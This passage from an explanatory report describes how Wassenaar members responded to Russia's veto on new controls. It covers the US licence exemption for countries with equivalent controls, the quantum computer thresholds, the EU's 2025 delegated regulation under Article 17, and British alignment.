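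The political problem can add to these technical ones. If one state holds up a proposal for two years, its performance figures may need revising, which gives delegations new technical questions to argue about. It then becomes harder to tell an honest study reserve from an obstructive one.

The United States, which SIPRI says was "until recently" a leading member of all four main regimes, has also become less involved. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced their contacts with foreign governments. Bromley and Maletta see the restrictions as part of declining American interest in multilateral cooperation on export controls, at a time when the Trump administration was using its own controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China.

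Having fewer American specialists at the meetings could slow the work. The United States had put forward some of the quantum proposals, and its specialists cannot easily explain their drafts or work out compromises from home. The Experts Group negotiates throughout the year, so travel limits imposed in March would have affected most of the 2025 round. The chair had no new controls to announce after that round.

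The timing suggests that the American withdrawal may have caused the poor result, but one year is too little evidence to show that it did. SIPRI attributes the failure of several proposed additions in 2025 to a Russian veto. The travel limits also came too late to explain why the same kinds of proposals failed under the Biden administration, which actively supported the regimes' work.

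## How have other members worked around the veto?

Governments that wanted the stalled controls could try to remove Russia from the Arrangement, set up a new body without it, or write the controls into their own laws. Nearly all the practical progress has come from national and EU law.

### Expelling Russia or starting again

American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024 at the Trade and Technology Council, their forum for coordinating policy. The phrase could mean excluding Russia or proceeding without it, and CSIS reports no conclusion on either option.

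Under the present rules, Russia could block its own expulsion and any new procedure for expelling members. There are few precedents in other organisations, though CSIS cites Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016. Trying to expel Russia could also drive away states that do not want to take sides, leaving what CSIS calls a "minus several" arrangement. India and Turkey, both members, have kept up relations with Moscow throughout the war.

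Members could found a new regime without Russia's agreement. CoCom's members replaced their own regime in the 1990s. But far more countries depend on the Wassenaar lists than ever depended on CoCom's, and CSIS warns that dissolving the Arrangement could undermine their domestic laws. A new body could preserve the technical work by copying the existing lists on its first day. Governments whose laws refer to Wassenaar would still have to amend those laws, and governments outside the new body would have to decide which list to follow.

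The founders would also have to agree on the new regime's purpose. According to CSIS, European governments fear that it would openly target China and so endanger their trade and investment there. Industry groups were also divided. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, wanted Wassenaar members to apply the proposed controls even if Russia vetoed them, while two Swedish trade associations wanted a separate EU regime.

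### Matching national controls

If the main suppliers of a technology all add the same control list entry to their own laws, a buyer needs a licence almost wherever it buys, and Russia cannot block the controls. These matching controls, which like-minded states adopt outside the regime, are called plurilateral controls.

According to the European Commission, Spain adopted controls on quantum computing and additive manufacturing in May 2023, and the Netherlands adopted controls on chip-making equipment that June. Many more governments followed in 2024. France acted in February, using the EU's dual-use regulation and a 2001 French decree, according to The Quantum Insider's *France Advances Quantum Technology Export Controls under New EU Regulation Framework* (2024). CSIS's timeline then lists the United Kingdom in March, Canada in June, Italy in July and Australia in August. The United States,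 the Netherlands and Japan introduced or expanded controls on successive days in early September, and Norway followed in October. Japan said its aim was to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement".

The American measure went furthest in linking these national controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) took effect on publication, on 6 September 2024. It created 18 entries and revised nine, covering quantum computers, some chip-making tools, GAAFET production technology, metal 3D printers and protective coatings for engine ceramics. Most of the new controls are numbered in a "900 series" to separate them from entries agreed in a regime.

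The rule requires a licence for every destination but exempts exports to countries with equivalent controls, under License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). The Bureau keeps a table showing which countries qualify for which items.

Suppose an American company wants to export a refrigerator for a large quantum computer that provides at least 600 milliwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. If the table lists the buyer's country for that item, the company can ship it without applying for a licence. Otherwise it has to apply. The Bureau presumes approval for a group of partner countries and denial for a group that includes China and Russia, and reviews all other applications case by case.

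The exemption gives other governments a reason to copy the American controls, since their companies then get easier access to American goods. A government that refuses loses that advantage but cannot stop others from adopting the controls, whereas any Wassenaar member can block a change to the control lists. CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced similar controls: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. The exemption covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them.

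The United States did not formally give up on Wassenaar. The Bureau notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to keep trying to add these technologies to the relevant regime's list.

### How the quantum computer entry spread

The American entry for quantum computers follows the draft that had stalled in Wassenaar. The table gives its full set of thresholds.

| Working physical qubits | Average two-qubit error at or below which a licence is needed |
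|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A machine with 150 qubits and an error rate of 0.2 per cent therefore falls outside the control, while one with 250 qubits and the same error rate needs a licence. The Bureau explains that the number of qubits measures progress in engineering and the error rate measures their quality. Larger machines can tolerate more errors because they have more qubits to correct them, so the error threshold rises with size. The count covers physical qubits, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control by counting only the much smaller number of error-corrected "logical" qubits.

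The matching national rules puzzled outsiders. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* found the same 34-qubit limit in France, Spain, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada, with no public explanation. DFN's *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024) reported the same limit in Germany and suspected "secret preliminary negotiations". The French embassy told New Scientist that the limits came from "multilateral negotiations", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*. It is fairly clear that these were the Wassenaar negotiations, because the Wassenaar draft contains the same numbers.

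DFN also objected that the limits covered machines too weak for practical use. The Bureau replied that a coming generation of computers with 34 or more qubits at these error rates "represents a high level of technological sophistication". The Bureau thus justifies the control by future machines, which leaves DFN's objection about the machines of 2024 unanswered.

American law also treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Temporary residents earn more than half of the country's quantum-related degrees, and the Bureau feared that requiring a licence for each Chinese employee, for example, would be "devastating" to progress in the field. It instead issued a general licence that lets employers share quantum technology with such staff if they report it every year. Two countries that adopt the same technical entry can therefore restrict different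 things in practice.

### The EU's legal route

The EU has a single market but, until 2025, had no common controls on the stalled items. Goods move freely between member states, while each government decides on exports to the rest of the world. The European Commission's January 2024 white paper gives the example of a Spanish company that cannot export a product directly because of a Spanish control. The company can sell it to a customer in an EU country that lacks the control, who can then export it legally.

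EU law already offered a partial remedy. When one government adopts a national list, the Commission publishes it and the others may apply it to their own exporters, but the first government does not find out whether they do. Most of the others used or planned to use individual notices to companies, which are not public, and some had no legal power to adopt such public controls. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (March 2024) reported that EU states were updating their lists with little coordination. The Council of the European Union (2025) later asked governments to voluntarily inform one another before adopting new lists and follow the scope of controls considered in the regimes.

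The white paper proposed adding the blocked items to the EU's common list, Annex I of the dual-use regulation, and described two ways to do it. The Commission could propose a new law, which would need to be adopted by both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Or it could issue a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that an existing law gives it. Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it. In May 2024 the Council was still considering a new law, according to Export Compliance Daily.

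The Commission chose the delegated act, but Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation lets it change the list only in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". The Commission had acknowledged in the white paper that, with narrow exceptions, the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes' decisions.

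The European Commission relied on the commitments that governments reported in May 2025. In its memorandum to Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, it argues that Article 17 covers commitments that governments have made as Wassenaar members but that "have not yet been added" to the Arrangement's list. Under this interpretation, the members' commitments provide the legal basis, and no decision by the regime is needed.

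The European Commission adopted the regulation on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. Its additions covered every group of technologies in the stalled proposals, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Stratfor's *EU* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Commission was adding items on its own for the first time.

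This reading of Article 17 is open to challenge. The governments made the commitment largely to one another, apparently to give the Commission something to implement. If such a commitment is enough, they can use Article 17 to add almost any item they all want, and the reference to the regimes does little to limit the Commission. Another difficulty is that Cyprus is not a member of the Arrangement, although the memorandum states that all the member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

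The Commission's best reply is that Article 17 refers to commitments accepted by member states and does not expressly require a regime to have adopted them. The items also came from Wassenaar's own negotiations rather than from the Commission. Parliament and the Council did not object within the two months allowed, and the regulation then entered into force. This makes a political challenge less likely, but it would not bind a court.

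Some of the unease is about power more than legal wording. According to WorldECR, the parliamentary research briefing says many experts see the regulation as a sign that the EU is "consolidating powers in export controls". National governments still hold the seats in Wassenaar and issue the licences, and a common list also helps protect them from retaliation. China, for example, would find it harder to punish one country for a control that all 27 member states apply. The white paper makes a similar point.

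**The United Kingdom** followed a month later. It had controlled many of the same items since 2024 under separate national codes. According to *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice from the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing authority, the government moved 17 of these controls to a new "500 series" in its main dual-use list from 16 December 2025. These cover items including quantum computers, GAAFET technology and advanced chips. The government also added six new entries, including ones for lithography machines and pellicles. The changes align Great Britain with Northern Ireland, where EU export controls apply directly.

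### Speed, coverage and legitimacy

Supporters of plurilateral controls value their speed and flexibility. CSIS reports that experts see licensing that exempts countries with equivalent controls as the future. It also reports that the present system already works as a "de facto multilateral regime".

The claim about speed is true of individual governments. The United States brought its September 2024 rule into force at once and invited comments afterwards. Groups of governments have been much slower. Two and a half years passed between Spain's quantum controls in May 2023 and the EU-wide ones in November 2025, almost the three years that CSIS gives for adding a technology in Wassenaar. But Wassenaar could not have adopted these items while Russia objected, so even a slow alternative was an improvement.

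This flexibility makes compliance harder for exporters, who have to check several lists that look alike but differ in coverage and exemptions. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU told the Commission that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules. For instance, the American controls on GAAFET technology include a general licence for certain existing collaborations in partner countries, but other governments need not offer the same exemption. The EU and British changes of late 2025 removed many of the differences within Europe. Agreement was easier because the governments worked from the same Wassenaar drafts. They may find it harder to match their controls on a technology that the Experts Group has never discussed.

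The 26 EU countries in the Arrangement, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway all now control at least some of the technologies whose listing has stalled. Together they make up 32 of the Arrangement's 42 members. The other ten include important members such as South Korea, India and Turkey, any of which may have adopted controls separately. Countries can join the 32 by passing equivalent laws, without a vote. But the United States decides what counts as equivalent for its exemption, and countries that join later have to accept thresholds that others wrote.

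The gaps matter more for goods that many countries make, because buyers can go elsewhere. A few governments can control the most advanced lithography machines because the leading supplier, ASML, is Dutch. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls and that nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. Japan's trade ministry has suggested closer cooperation with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which is a Wassenaar member.

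Such countries may be harder to persuade without the regime's endorsement. SIPRI argues that widespread controls aimed at specific states, or serving only strategic interests, could weaken the legitimacy of export controls in general. Hawkins (2024), in *The U.S. will impose new export controls on quantum computing*, described the American rule in those terms, as aligning the United States with allies working to thwart advances in China and other adversarial countries.

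Defenders can answer that the new entries name no country and that the American rule requires a licence for every destination. The rule treats countries differently only in its exemptions and in licensing decisions, and Wassenaar has always left licensing to its members. This is a good answer to the charge that the technical thresholds themselves are aimed at China. It is less likely to reassure a non-member, because its companies need licences that companies in an American partner country may not need, and the rule presumes that licences for China will be denied.

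Smaller allies have also lost some protection. The Netherlands has an effective veto in Wassenaar but less leverage against Washington outside it. According to WorldECR, the Dutch cooperated with American restrictions on advanced lithography machines, but in October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two older generations made only by ASML. CSIS expects that Washington may act unilaterally again if its partners do not adopt equivalent controls.

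By late 2026 the EU had begun to treat its workaround as routine. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission lists the 2025 regulation among seven ordinary uses of its delegated powers and asks to keep those powers for another five years. It published the report on 24 July, more than seven months after the legal deadline and less than seven weeks before the original five-year term ended. The Commission's November 2026 control list update again included commitments made outside the plenary.
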